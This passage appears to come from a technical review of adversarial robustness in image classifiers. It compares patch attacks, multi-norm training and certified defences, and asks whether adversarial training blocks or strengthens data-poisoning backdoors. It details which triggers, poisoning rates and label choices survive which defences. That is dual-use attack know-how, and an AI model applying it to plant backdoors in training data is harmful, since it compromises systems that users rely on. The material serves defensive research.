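| Ordinary | 99.30% | 80.69% | 41.21% | 9.76% | 5.75% |
| PGD, budget raised to 16/255 | 94.15% | 48.26% | 34.38% | 23.54% | 19.02% |
| Rectangles of 100×50 pixels | 99.30% | 98.72% | 97.83% | 81.24% | 24.19% |
| Rectangles of 70×70 pixels | 99.41% | 98.37% | 97.29% | 63.23% | 44.14% |

At a patch size of 5%, every PGD-trained network tested did worse than the ordinary network. At 10%, the PGD-trained networks' accuracy ranged from 21.15% to 53.58% across settings, and a few beat the ordinary network. Training on rectangles kept accuracy above 96% up to a patch size of 15%, but the protection collapsed when the patch was two and a half times as large as the rectangle used in training.

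The results for traffic signs were less extreme. Under a 10% patch, accuracy was 58.62% for the ordinary network, 70.21% for the best PGD-trained one and 88.41% for one trained on rectangles. In another test, stickers on stop signs reduced accuracy to 25% for the ordinary network, 42.5% with PGD training and 90.5% with rectangles. That test had only 40 stop signs, and training on rectangles lowered accuracy on unaltered signs of all types from 98.69% to 92.51%. Still, the protection extended to shapes not used in training, since the stickers formed a group of small shapes and the spectacles were not rectangular either. Wu and colleagues added all the patterns digitally, and they expect real stickers to be less effective because these must also work from different viewpoints.

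A universal patch is easier to resist than one designed for a particular image. Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, tested image-specific patches of 8×8 pixels, which cover 6.25% of a 32×32 image. After each step of optimising the patch's pixels, their attack tries moving the patch two pixels up, down, left or right and keeps the move that raises the loss most. The patch must stay outside the central 10×10 pixels so it cannot simply cover the object. Each training batch is half patched images and half clean ones.

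Rao and colleagues tested each network on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs, counting an image as correctly classified only if it survived all 33 runs of an attack. Their error rates correspond to these accuracies:

| Training | CIFAR-10, patch in a fixed place | CIFAR-10, patch can move | Signs, patch in a fixed place | Signs, patch can move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 1.2% |
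| Patches with random content | 5.5% | 0.1% | 93.3% | 20.1% |
| Adversarial patches in a fixed place | 36.6% | 14.9% | 97.0% | 6.1% |
| Adversarial patches in random places | 49.0% | 36.7% | 96.6% | 83.6% |
| Adversarial patches that can move | 72.1% | 54.9% | 96.7% | 89.4% |

On traffic signs, training with the patch in a fixed place gave 97.0% accuracy when the attacker used the same place, but only 6.1% when the attacker moved the patch. A defender who tested only the position used in training would have missed this drop. Covering training images with random patches, a common way to make networks tolerate hidden objects, gave almost no protection on CIFAR-10.

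Training with the movable patch gave the best protection on CIFAR-10 in this comparison, but it took more computation. When Rao and colleagues gave each method the same number of passes through the network, random placement with a longer search for the patch's content reached 64.3% accuracy against movable patches, while full location search reached 43.5%. On traffic signs, a form of location search that needed less computation still did better than random placement, with 89.6% accuracy compared with 80.0%.

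Rao and colleagues' defence also worked against universal patches. One such patch, aimed at a single class, reduced the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 25.2%, while the network trained on movable patches was still 90.9% accurate. Training on these patches raised accuracy on clean images from 90.3% to 91.2% on CIFAR-10 and left it at 97.3% on traffic signs. Rao and colleagues suggest that learning to classify patched images does not interfere with recognising clean ones because the two are so different. This does not always hold, since Wu and colleagues saw accuracy on clean images fall on US traffic signs.

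### Attacks of a different type from those in training

Patches are one of several attacks that can exceed the usual budget, which limits the largest change to any single pixel value (the L∞ norm). Other budgets limit the sum of the sizes of all the changes (L1) or their overall length, computed like a distance in space (L2). An L1 budget lets an attacker make large changes to a few pixels. An attacker can also rotate the picture or shift it sideways, which changes many pixel values by large amounts but leaves the content of the picture the same.

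*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) measured how far robustness to one type of image change extends to others. A CIFAR-10 network trained against L∞ changes of up to 4/255 kept 71.0% accuracy against that attack. When the attacker could choose between an L∞ change and an L1 change for each image, accuracy fell to 16.4%. The L1 limit was 2,000 steps on the 0–255 scale, enough to switch about eight of the image's 3,072 colour values from one extreme to the other. When the choice was between an L∞ change and a rotation of up to 30 degrees with a shift of up to three pixels, accuracy fell to 8.7%. A network trained on rotations and shifts had no resistance to L∞ changes. Tramèr and Boneh cite similar results on ImageNet by Kang and colleagues, whose networks resisted the type of change used in training but not the others.

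The obvious remedy is to train on all the attack types together. The program runs every attack on each image, then trains on either the most harmful result or all of them. Training on the most harmful result gave 61.1% accuracy when the attacker could choose between L∞ and L1 changes, and 65.7% when the choice was between L∞ changes and rotations. These are large gains, although separate networks, each tested only on its own type, reached 71.0% for L∞ and 66.2% for L1. The computation needed for training grows in proportion to the number of types.

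Some of the remaining loss may be unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh proved that two kinds of robustness can conflict in a simple problem with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has one strong feature, x₀, which equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. It also has many weak features, x₁ to x_d, which are random numbers with variance 1 and a small average of yη. Two attackers have different powers:

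- The L∞ attacker can change every feature by up to 2η. This is too little to flip the strong feature, but it shifts the average of every weak feature from yη to −yη.
- The L1 attacker can make changes that add up to 2. This is exactly enough to flip the strong feature from +1 to −1 or back.

Suppose the L1 attacker flips the strong feature of inputs from class +1, while the L∞ attacker shifts the weak features of inputs from class −1. Both groups now have a strong feature typical of −1 and weak features typical of +1. Their distributions are identical, so any answer a classifier gives is wrong for one of the groups. The same happens with the classes exchanged, so every classifier has an error of at least 1/2 averaged over the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer. Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar but slightly weaker limit for L∞ changes combined with rotations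 and shifts. They note that such distributions are much simpler than real images, so the proof does not show that the conflict is inevitable in practice.

Two further experiments show limits to training on several attack types. In the first, attacks that combined two types, for instance a small rotation followed by a faint L∞ change, reduced the accuracy of a network trained on both from 65.7% to 56.0%. In the second, networks trained against L∞, L1 and L2 attacks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, appeared to resist gradient-based attacks of all three types, but their accuracy was only about 50% when the evaluation included gradient-free attacks. The networks had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, which removes the gradient at the many black pixels in these images. A larger change that crosses the threshold can still cause an error.

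Later work tries to reduce the conflict through better training. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) gives another way to train against several norms. It also suggests that repeated attacks from new starting points could lower Tramèr and Boneh's accuracies, although Tramèr and Boneh report using 20 such restarts on CIFAR-10. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) extends multi-norm training to certificates that cover L2 and L∞ changes together. Both require the defender to specify the types of change in advance.

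### Certified defences against patches

The measured accuracy of a patch-trained network depends on how hard the attacker searches. Rao and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained on randomly placed patches, and its accuracy was 83.2% under a 50-step search but 42.8% under a 1,000-step search. A longer search might find more errors, whereas a certificate covers every patch up to a stated size.

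One way to obtain certificates is to train with interval bound propagation, which calculates, layer by layer, the range of values each part of the network could take if the pixels under the patch could have any value. The network learns to give the correct class the highest score throughout that range. Rao and colleagues considered its certified accuracy too low for many practical uses, even for patches of 2×2 or 5×5 pixels.

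*PatchCleanser* (2021) obtains its certificates by masking parts of the image at test time, and it works with any image classifier. The defender sets the largest patch size to guard against and chooses a set of masks so that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it is. The program then classifies many copies of the image with one or two masks applied. A copy with the patch covered contains nothing that the attacker controls. If the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, the patch cannot change the final answer. The copy with the patch covered will get the correct label, and any copy that gets a wrong label will change its answer once the program adds the mask that covers the patch.

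This proof holds however the attacker designs the patch, provided the object remains recognisable with two areas hidden. Every prediction takes many runs of the classifier. The guarantee covers only patches up to the chosen size, not a faint pattern spread over the whole image, against which masking is of little use. Patch training has no guarantee, but it needs only one run per prediction and, in Wu and colleagues' tests, still helped against patches somewhat larger than those in training.

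### Results for CLIP-type classifiers

CLIP learns to match pictures with captions. It classifies a picture by comparing it with a short description of each class, so the user can change the classes without retraining. Most of the training defences that *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists adjust an existing model instead of training one from scratch, and they usually change the image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) describes two of these methods, TeCoA and FARE. Both fine-tune the encoder on adversarial images, but only TeCoA uses labels.

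*X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) tested both methods with universal triggers. The encoders had been adversarially trained with an L∞ budget of 2/255, but remained vulnerable to adversarial patches and L2 perturbations. As in the earlier findings on faces and CIFAR-10, robustness to small changes in each pixel did not reliably extend to patches or other norms in these larger models. The budget was only a quarter of the 8/255 common on CIFAR-10, so the test does not show how CLIP would fare after stronger training. *X-Transfer Attacks* notes that training against several types of perturbation, which helped Tramèr and Boneh's smaller networks, was still unexplored for CLIP.

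## Does adversarial training on poisoned data prevent a backdoor?

Adversarial training on poisoned data stops some backdoors, leaves others intact, and makes some weak ones far stronger. The result depends mainly on the form of the trigger, the labels on the poisoned images, and the image changes that training allows.

The defender in these experiments does not know which images the attacker has altered, and so trains on poisoned and clean images in the same way, keeping the dataset's labels. The network is therefore trained many times on images that contain a slightly distorted trigger and are labeled as the attacker's target class.

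### Weak patches on correctly labelled images

Weng and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on the same kind of poisoned data, one ordinarily and one adversarially, and compared how often the backdoor worked. They used a simple convolutional network for MNIST, a ResNet-32 for CIFAR-10 and a pretrained ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The adversarial training used PGD with a budget of 0.3 of the full pixel scale on MNIST and 8/255 on the other two datasets. The trigger was a patch in the bottom-right corner, 3×3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21×21 on ImageNet.

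The experiment used a deliberately weak clean-label attack. It left out the alterations that Turner and colleagues had needed to make such attacks work, because those alterations resemble the ones in adversarial training and could have distorted the comparison.

The poisoning rate was 5% of the training examples, all from the target class. On CIFAR-10, that is half of the class. On ImageNet, a single class holds only about 0.1% of the images, so the 5% cannot refer to the whole training set there.

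| Images | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

On ImageNet, adversarial training made the network much easier to backdoor. The attack barely affected the ordinary network, but the adversarially trained network assigned nearly two thirds of the triggered images to the target class. Adversarial training also lowered clean accuracy by 17 points.

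Weng and colleagues then made the attack weaker still, by shrinking the patch, poisoning fewer images or placing the patch in a random corner of each image. Each cell gives the attack success rate after ordinary training, followed by the rate after adversarial training:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.2% → 67.2% | 64.1% → 99.9% | 3.9% → 65.4% |
| Patch two thirds as wide | 15.0% → 62.5% | 47.1% → 99.9% | 3.2% → 49.6% |
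| Patch one third as wide | 12.2% → 57.0% | 31.1% → 69.8% | 3.7% → 18.2% |
| Half as many poisoned images | 11.4% → 58.0% | 30.8% → 95.4% | 1.6% → 46.6% |
| A fifth as many poisoned images | 8.4% → 52.6% | 15.2% → 88.9% | 0.6% → 20.8% |
| Patch in a random corner | 4.6% → 59.9% | 31.4% → 95.1% | 3.4% → 63.5% |

Adversarial training raised the backdoor's success rate in every case. On CIFAR-10, a single-pixel patch, one third of the original width, still worked on 69.8% of the test images. The attack succeeded more often against the adversarially trained network with a fifth of the poisoned images (88.9%) than against the ordinary network with all of them (64.1%).

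The effect also appeared with two other types of trigger. One removed the blue component from the pixels in a small region, and its success rate rose from 33.5% to 72.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 1.1% to 16.4% on ImageNet. The other was a watermark, and its success rate rose from 17.7% to 84.9% on MNIST and from 13.4% to 46.8% on ImageNet. The increase was smaller on CIFAR-10, from 84.2% to 90.9%, because the watermark already worked well on the ordinary network.

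Changing the adversarial training did not remove the effect either. In supplementary tests by Weng and colleagues, the attack success rate was 99.9% on CIFAR-10 and 54.1% on ImageNet when training used an L2 budget instead of a per-pixel one. Doubling the number of filters in each layer barely changed the results. One-step FGSM training increased the success rate less, to 83.7% on CIFAR-10 and 18.8% on ImageNet. Training with interval bound propagation, a method that provides robustness certificates, also increased it.

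Weng and colleagues describe their finding as a trade-off in which making a network more resistant to adversarial examples makes it less resistant to backdoors. Two of their own results fit this description poorly, because a large change in one kind of resistance came with little or no change in the other. Both involve denoising layers, which smooth the features inside a network. On CIFAR-10, adding these layers without adversarial training raised the backdoor attack's success rate from 64.1% to 99.6%, but robust accuracy stayed at 0%. On MNIST, a network with both denoising layers and adversarial training had 90.6% robust accuracy, but the attack succeeded only 20.8% of the time, compared with 17.2% for the ordinary network.

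One conference reviewer of the paper by Weng and colleagues considered poisoning half of a class "not very realistic", but accepted that the tests with fewer poisoned images supported the same conclusion. Another wanted results for networks of intermediate robustness, because testing only the two extremes does not show how the effect changes between them. By the end of the review, a third thought the effect was real but its cause was still unclear.

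### Varying the type and size of the training changes

Gao and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had reached pessimistic conclusions because they tried too few kinds of adversarial training. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 data poisoned with six attacks and varied the changes that adversarial training could make to each image.

In per-pixel training, each value could change by up to a budget between 4/255 and 16/255. They also tried L2 budgets. In spatial training, the program moves pixels to new positions instead of changing their values. It looks for the most harmful movement:

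max L(θ, T(x, w), y), where no entry of w differs from γ by more than ε

T(x, w) is the image x with its pixels moved according to w, and γ is the value of w that leaves every pixel in place. The spatial budget ε ranged from 0.025 to 0.1. It limits movement, not changes in brightness, so a value of 0.025 is not comparable with a per-pixel budget of 8/255.

Three of the attacks used patches. The first was a 3×3 checkerboard on 0.5% of the training images, all with correct labels. Per-pixel training at first made this attack stronger, as Weng and colleagues had found. The success rate rose with the budget and was 100% at 12/255, where clean accuracy had dropped to about 80%. The success rate fell to nearly zero only at about 16/255, where clean accuracy was about 70%. Spatial training with the smallest budget, 0.025, also brought the success rate close to zero but kept clean accuracy at about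 85%.

Spatial training also worked against the other two patch attacks. The attack by Turner and colleagues puts a pattern in all four corners of the image. In the Trojan attack, the attacker computes the patch from the responses of neurons in an existing network.

The other three attacks changed the whole image, and the results were nearly reversed. With a Hello Kitty overlay at a blend ratio of 0.1 on 5% of the images, Gao and colleagues measured 98.47% attack success after ordinary training. Per-pixel training at 4/255 reduced this to 4.56% but lowered clean accuracy from 94.50% to 87.17%. Spatial training reduced attack success only to about 80% and did not remove the backdoor even at a budget of 0.1.

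A faint wave pattern was harder to suppress. Its success rate fell close to zero only with per-pixel training at 12/255, where clean accuracy was about 78%, and spatial training again failed. The image warp from *WaNet* was the easiest to stop, and both per-pixel and spatial training stopped it.

Adversarial training can suppress a trigger that exceeds the training budget. With a budget of 8/255, Gao and colleagues almost eliminated the effect of overlays with blend ratios up to 0.15 and greatly weakened one at 0.2, even though the overlay can change a pixel value by about six times as much as training allowed. The 3×3 patch also exceeded the budget, but training with a per-pixel limit of 8/255 strengthened its effect.

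Searching for harmful changes costs much more computation than adding random ones, so Gao and colleagues tested whether random changes would do as well. For each trigger, they compared the type of adversarial training that works against it with random changes of a similar kind:

| Trigger | Training | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 patch | Ordinary | 94.82% | 100.00% |
| 3×3 patch | Spatial adversarial, budget 0.025 | 84.21% | 3.03% |
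| 3×3 patch | Random movement, strength 0.1 | 83.68% | 44.98% |
| 3×3 patch | Random movement, strength 0.15 | 80.49% | 9.89% |
| Overlay | Ordinary | 94.50% | 98.47% |
| Overlay | Per-pixel adversarial, 4/255 | 87.17% | 4.56% |
| Overlay | Random noise, strength 0.1 | 86.92% | 56.86% |
| Overlay | Random noise, strength 0.2 | 79.38% | 12.53% |

At about the same clean accuracy as adversarial training, random changes still let the backdoor work on roughly half of the test images. Stronger random changes weakened the backdoor further, but they also lowered clean accuracy more than adversarial training did. Searching for harmful changes therefore adds protection that blurring or noise alone does not provide.

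When Gao and colleagues made each training change 90% adversarial and 10% random, clean accuracy rose by one or two percentage points and the attack success rate barely changed. At 60% adversarial and 40% random, the defence stopped working in most cases. They also tried mixup and cutmix, two standard techniques that combine pairs of training images. Both weakened clean-label patches but did far less against patches with false labels.

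False labels made spatial training less reliable as well. Budgets of 0.025 or 0.05 greatly reduced the success rate of clean-label patches. A budget of 0.075 worked against dirty-label patches at most poisoning rates but failed when the attacker had altered 10% of the training images. Gao and colleagues argue that an attacker would rarely control so much of the data. That is plausible for images collected from many websites, but less so if one supplier provides a large part of the dataset.

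The division between patches and whole-image triggers also held on CIFAR-100 and on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The experiments on the ImageNet subset used dirty-label patches because clean-label patches had worked on fewer than 20% of the test images. They therefore show which training suppresses a strong patch, but they don't test the large increase that Weng and colleagues saw with weak patches on the full ImageNet.

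### Seven attacks at one budget

In *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2024) tested plain adversarial training as a baseline for their own defence, which first removes some of the training images. They applied the same procedure to seven attacks on three datasets, using ten-step PGD with a per-pixel budget of 8/255. The networks were ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, and ResNet-34 for Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

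Six of the attacks changed labels and poisoned 10% of the training images. The seventh was Turner and colleagues' clean-label patch attack. It poisoned half of the target class on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs, and the entire class on Tiny-ImageNet. The attack success rates after adversarial training were:

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple patch (BadNets) | 100.00% | 100.00% | 99.87% |
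| Computed patch (Trojan) | 100.00% | 100.00% | 99.03% |
| Clean-label patch | 99.97% | 69.59% | 97.68% |
| Stripes that differ between images | 99.83% | 100.00% | 99.87% |
| Blended overlay | 3.37% | 13.73% | 3.26% |
| Faint overlay that differs between images | 7.57% | 2.11% | 3.47% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 3.61% | 2.01% | 4.32% |

The four patch-type attacks succeeded on almost every image, with one exception on traffic signs. The success rates of the whole-image attacks mostly fell below 8%. A rate of 3% or 4% on CIFAR-10 is close to what a network without a backdoor would show. These networks misclassified about 17% of ordinary images, and if those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 2% of images would be assigned to the target class.

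The stripes survived this training even though they changed from one image to the next, so a backdoor does not need a fixed pattern to withstand it. The overlay that also changed between images did not survive. A trigger's visibility therefore seems to matter more than whether it stays the same, and Zhao and Wressnegger also divide the attacks by visibility.

A defender could not have told from clean or robust accuracy which networks had a backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on clean data had 83.47% clean accuracy and 45.32% robust accuracy under ten-step PGD. The network with a fully working patch backdoor scored slightly higher on both, at 83.72% and 46.28%.

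Zhao and Wressnegger also varied the perturbation limit used in adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The overlay and warp triggers began to lose their effect at 2/255, and training at 8/255 suppressed them. The patch triggers still worked at 8/255, and the triggered images were even harder to move out of the target class with small pixel changes.

For every trigger tested, the attack success rate after adversarial training fell as the poisoning rate was reduced from 10% towards 0.1%. At low rates, the training became effective even against patches. The table shows patches succeeding completely when the attacker controls a tenth of the data, but an attacker with only a few dozen images would do worse against the same defence.

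### Where the studies agree and conflict

Weng and colleagues found that attack success increased after adversarial training, while Zhao and Wressnegger found that backdoors survived it. Dirty-label patches already work almost perfectly after ordinary training. Weng and colleagues measured 100% success for such a patch on CIFAR-10 and 98.1% on ImageNet, and Zhao and Wressnegger found that patches still reached 100% with only 1% of the images poisoned. An attack that starts at 100% cannot improve, so if it is still at 100% after adversarial training, the training has failed to help, but the result is not evidence that it made the network more vulnerable.

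The evidence that adversarial training increases vulnerability to backdoors comes from weak clean-label attacks. The senior reviewer of Weng and colleagues' paper proposed claiming only that robust models are more likely to learn triggers that agree with the image's class. Later work often states the result more broadly. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) reports a "general observation" that models made robust to certain attacks may become more vulnerable to backdoors. In the other two studies, however, robust training made models less vulnerable to the overlays and warps tested.

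The narrower finding still matters to a defender, because it shows that adversarial training can make a clean-label attack easier. Turner and colleagues found that plain clean-label patches on a quarter of a CIFAR-10 class mostly failed. With the same share of a class poisoned, Weng and colleagues' attack succeeded 30.8% of the time after ordinary training and 95.4% of the time after adversarial training. An attacker who expects the defender to use per-pixel adversarial training can therefore skip the elaborate preparation and still leave every label correct, which makes the poisoned images harder to find.

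The studies disagree about whether patch attacks still work after adversarial training with a budget of 16/255. Gao and colleagues reported success rates near zero and called the earlier findings incomplete for ignoring the size of the budget. But Weng and colleagues had tested 16/255 on CIFAR-10 in their supplement. The attack still succeeded on every image, and clean accuracy fell to 62.8%.

The difference is most likely due to the poisoning rate. Weng and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training images and Gao and colleagues 0.5%, and Zhao and Wressnegger's results show that adversarial training works better when fewer images are poisoned. This explanation is untested, because the networks and patches also differed and neither study varied the poisoning rate at this budget. In both studies, the adversarially trained network misclassified at least three in ten ordinary images, which makes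 adversarial training a poor defence even if it removes the backdoor.

Spatial training is the better choice against patches, but the evidence for it comes from one research group and mostly from low poisoning rates. When 10% of the training data was poisoned, dirty-label patches defeated both per-pixel training, tested by Zhao and Wressnegger, and spatial training, tested by Gao and colleagues. Spatial training alone also leaves a model exposed to overlays, so Gao and colleagues combined it with per-pixel training.

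Whether per-pixel training suppresses a whole-image trigger may also depend on the labels. The overlays and warps it suppressed at 8/255 or less all came with false labels. The wave pattern that Gao and colleagues could suppress only at 12/255 came from an attack designed to keep labels correct. The watermark tested by Weng and colleagues also had correct labels, and it became more effective at 8/255. These triggers differ in more than their labels, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to assume that per-pixel training will remove every faint trigger. Planting the same overlay with and without false labels would test the effect of labels directly.

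*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) reports a similar result on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using a backdoor in which an added "X" makes the network classify an image as "0". After ordinary training, the backdoor worked on all of the test images at every level of poisoning tried. After PGD training, it worked on at most 5%. Weng and colleagues found the opposite on MNIST with clean labels.

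The training errors suggest that the PGD-trained network learned the digits but not the false labels. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), a thesis that presents the same experiment, reports that with 5% of the data poisoned, the ordinary network misclassified 1% of the training set and the PGD-trained network misclassified 7%. On unpoisoned data, the PGD-trained network had misclassified 2%. The difference of five percentage points equals the share of data that was poisoned.

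The budget may explain why this did not happen with dirty-label patches on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training on MNIST commonly allows each pixel to change by 0.3 of the full scale, as Weng and colleagues did, which is almost ten times 8/255. A digit on a black background remains recognisable after such a change, but a colour photograph may not, so a defender cannot simply use the larger budget for photographs.

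### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Some newer triggers that differ from the familiar patch designs also survive adversarial training. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) introduces an attack called Grond, whose trigger is a type of adversarial perturbation. In tests on CIFAR-10 with three network designs, adversarial training did not lower the backdoor's success rate, even though it might be expected to work especially well against such a trigger. It made the networks much more robust to PGD attacks, which compute new perturbations, but this resistance did not carry over to the perturbation that the attacker had already taught the networks to recognise.

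Another type of backdoor is triggered by a whole kind of picture rather than an added pattern. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026), the trigger pictures belong to none of the classifier's proper classes, and the poisoned network assigns them all to a class the attacker chose. Some of the poisoned networks had adversarial training at 4/255 and 8/255, partly on generated images. The paper reports that the attack success rate in the poisoned networks was close to their ordinary accuracy. Many of these networks also put other unfamiliar pictures into the poisoned class.

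Per-pixel or spatial adversarial training is not meant to cover this type of attack. A picture of an unfamiliar object still shows that object after every pixel has changed by 8/255 or moved slightly, and the network has no correctly labelled examples of the object to learn from.

Neither study repeats the earlier comparisons on large networks. The three main studies mostly used ResNets with 18 to 50 layers. The CIFAR-10 networks most robust to adversarial examples are much larger, with 300 million parameters or more. The only direct evidence about size comes from Weng and colleagues, who doubled the width of their networks. On CIFAR-10, the wider network was slightly harder to backdoor after ordinary training (52.6% against 64.1% for the original) but just as easy after adversarial training (99.8% against 99.9%). On ImageNet, the wider network was easier to backdoor after both kinds of training.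 Nobody appears to have tested whether the largest robust networks, which learn mostly from synthetic images that an attacker may not control, behave the same way.

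## Why does adversarial training suppress some triggers and not others?

Adversarial training tends to suppress a trigger when small changes to the image can cancel the trigger's effect on the network. Otherwise, the trigger usually survives and may grow stronger. The usual explanation is that adversarial training stops a network from relying on the many faint features that help predict an image's label, so the network depends more on bold features, such as a sticker that appears in only one class.

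### A worked example

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, describe a simple classification problem in which this shift can be calculated. The numbers below are an illustration based on their problem. There are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and each input has two kinds of feature:

- One bold feature equals y in 80% of inputs and −y in the other 20%.
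- Each of 10,000 faint features is a random number with mean 0.02y and variance 1.

The sign of a single faint feature matches the class only 50.8% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 does much better. It has mean 0.02y and standard deviation 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so its mean lies two standard deviations on the correct side of zero:

Pr[ the average has the right sign ] = Φ(0.02/0.01) = Φ(2) ≈ 97.7%

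where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An ordinary classifier does best by relying on the faint features, since the bold one is right only 80% of the time.

Now suppose an attack can change every feature by up to 0.04. Shifting each faint feature by 0.04 towards the wrong class moves its mean from 0.02y to −0.02y, and the accuracy of the average falls to Φ(−2), about 2.3%. The same attack can only reduce a bold feature of 1 to 0.96, so its sign stays the same and it is still right 80% of the time. A classifier trained against this attack does best by ignoring the faint features, even though its clean accuracy falls to 80%. Tsipras and colleagues proved such a result for a standard linear classifier, with faint features at least twice as strong as these.

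A clean-label attacker now adds a trigger feature that equals 1 in half of the training inputs from class +1 and 0 everywhere else. Small changes can lower this feature only to 0.96. The ordinary classifier misclassifies 2.3% of the poisoned inputs, so learning the trigger can correct few errors. The robust classifier misclassifies 20% of them, so the trigger can correct almost nine times as many. This fits Weng and colleagues' results, in which weak patches on correctly labelled images became much more effective after adversarial training.

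In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to inputs from class −1 and labels them +1. The inputs' other features mostly indicate class −1, so both classifiers must use the trigger to fit the poisoned inputs. This helps explain why dirty-label patches already work almost perfectly after ordinary training.

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, derived a formula that expresses the advantage of bold features as a cost. For a linear model that predicts a number Y from features X with weights w, the worst squared error under a per-feature budget ε is

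( |Y − ⟨X, w⟩| + ε·‖w‖₁ )²

Here ⟨X, w⟩ is the model's prediction and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Large weights increase the worst-case error because an attack can exploit them. A trigger of height 1 needs a weight of 1 to raise the prediction by 1, which adds 0.04 to the worst-case error when ε = 0.04. The faint features, with means of 0.02, need weights that add up to 50 for the same increase in the prediction, which adds 2 to the worst-case error.

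### Evidence from trained networks

Weng and colleagues used saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the prediction, to find out what their networks had learned. They compared the maps for a clean and a poisoned ImageNet picture. The adversarially trained network relied more on features that a person would recognise, and Weng and colleagues concluded that it learned the trigger because the trigger was also a robust feature.

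Tsipras and colleagues had seen a similar difference in networks trained on clean data. The maps of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible parts of the image, while the maps of ordinary networks looked like noise. The researchers also trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while the robust one ignored pixels below a certain level of correlation.

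One reviewer of the paper by Weng and colleagues still found their explanation "too weak and not systematically investigated", because it rested on a single image example. The reviewer asked whether making a network less sensitive to its input would be enough to increase its vulnerability to backdoors. Weng and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by adding a penalty on the size of the input gradient, which measures how quickly the loss changes as the pixels change:

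| Strength of the penalty | Robust accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 45.3% |
| 0.005 | 0.7% | 80.2% |
| 0.01 | 2.5% | 88.9% |
| 0.035 | 13.2% | 99.3% |

The penalty made the backdoor succeed almost every time, even though training involved no search for harmful images. Most of the increase in the backdoor's success rate came while robust accuracy was still below 1%, so the vulnerability does not depend on the network resisting adversarial attacks. Training with TRADES had a similar effect, raising the success rate from 27.5% to 98.8%.

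Reducing sensitivity can help or hinder the attacker. Weng and colleagues also tried Lipschitz regularisation, another way to limit how fast the output changes with the input. Used without adversarial training, it raised attack success on CIFAR-10 from 64.1% to 75.6% but lowered it on MNIST from 17.2% to 5.7%.

Weng and colleagues had found that robust networks rely on different features and so pick up triggers that agree with the image's class. The senior reviewer therefore preferred a narrower claim to a general trade-off. Later results on overlays support this objection, since adversarial training would have strengthened the overlays too if the trade-off were general.

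Weng and colleagues also reported a counterexample to their own explanation, the trigger that removes the blue component from a small region. They describe it as non-robust from a human point of view, yet adversarial training strengthened it. This is a problem for the idea that robust networks learn triggers because people would notice them too. It is less of a problem for the numerical version of the explanation, which compares the size of the trigger with the changes used in training. Even if the trigger looks faint to a person, lowering a blue value from 120 to 0 is 15 times the change that a budget of 8/255 allows.

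Studies without poisoning provide separate evidence. Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained networks on five image datasets and found that they relied on backgrounds more than ordinary networks did. Like a trigger, a background can predict the label without being part of the object. The effect was larger after training with an L2 budget than with a per-pixel one. In their linear model, an L2 attacker has to divide one budget among all the features, so using more features, including misleading ones, protects the classifier. A per-pixel attacker can change every feature at once, and the classifier relies more on misleading features only if their values are larger than those of the real ones.

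*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) reports that training with per-pixel changes can also reduce a network's reliance on misleading features. This happens when those features are correlated with the labels but don't dominate, or when the real features of the object are easy to learn.

### Whether the training budget decides the outcome

A simpler explanation is that adversarial training suppresses triggers no larger than the perturbations it trains against, but not larger ones. Some evidence supports the first half. Zhao and colleagues trained on "unlearnable" CIFAR-10 data, in which the images are correctly labeled but all images in a class share a faint pattern. With patterns of up to 8/255, an ordinary network learned the patterns instead of the pictures and was 9.85% accurate on clean images, no better than guessing. Adversarial training raised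 this to 86.32%.

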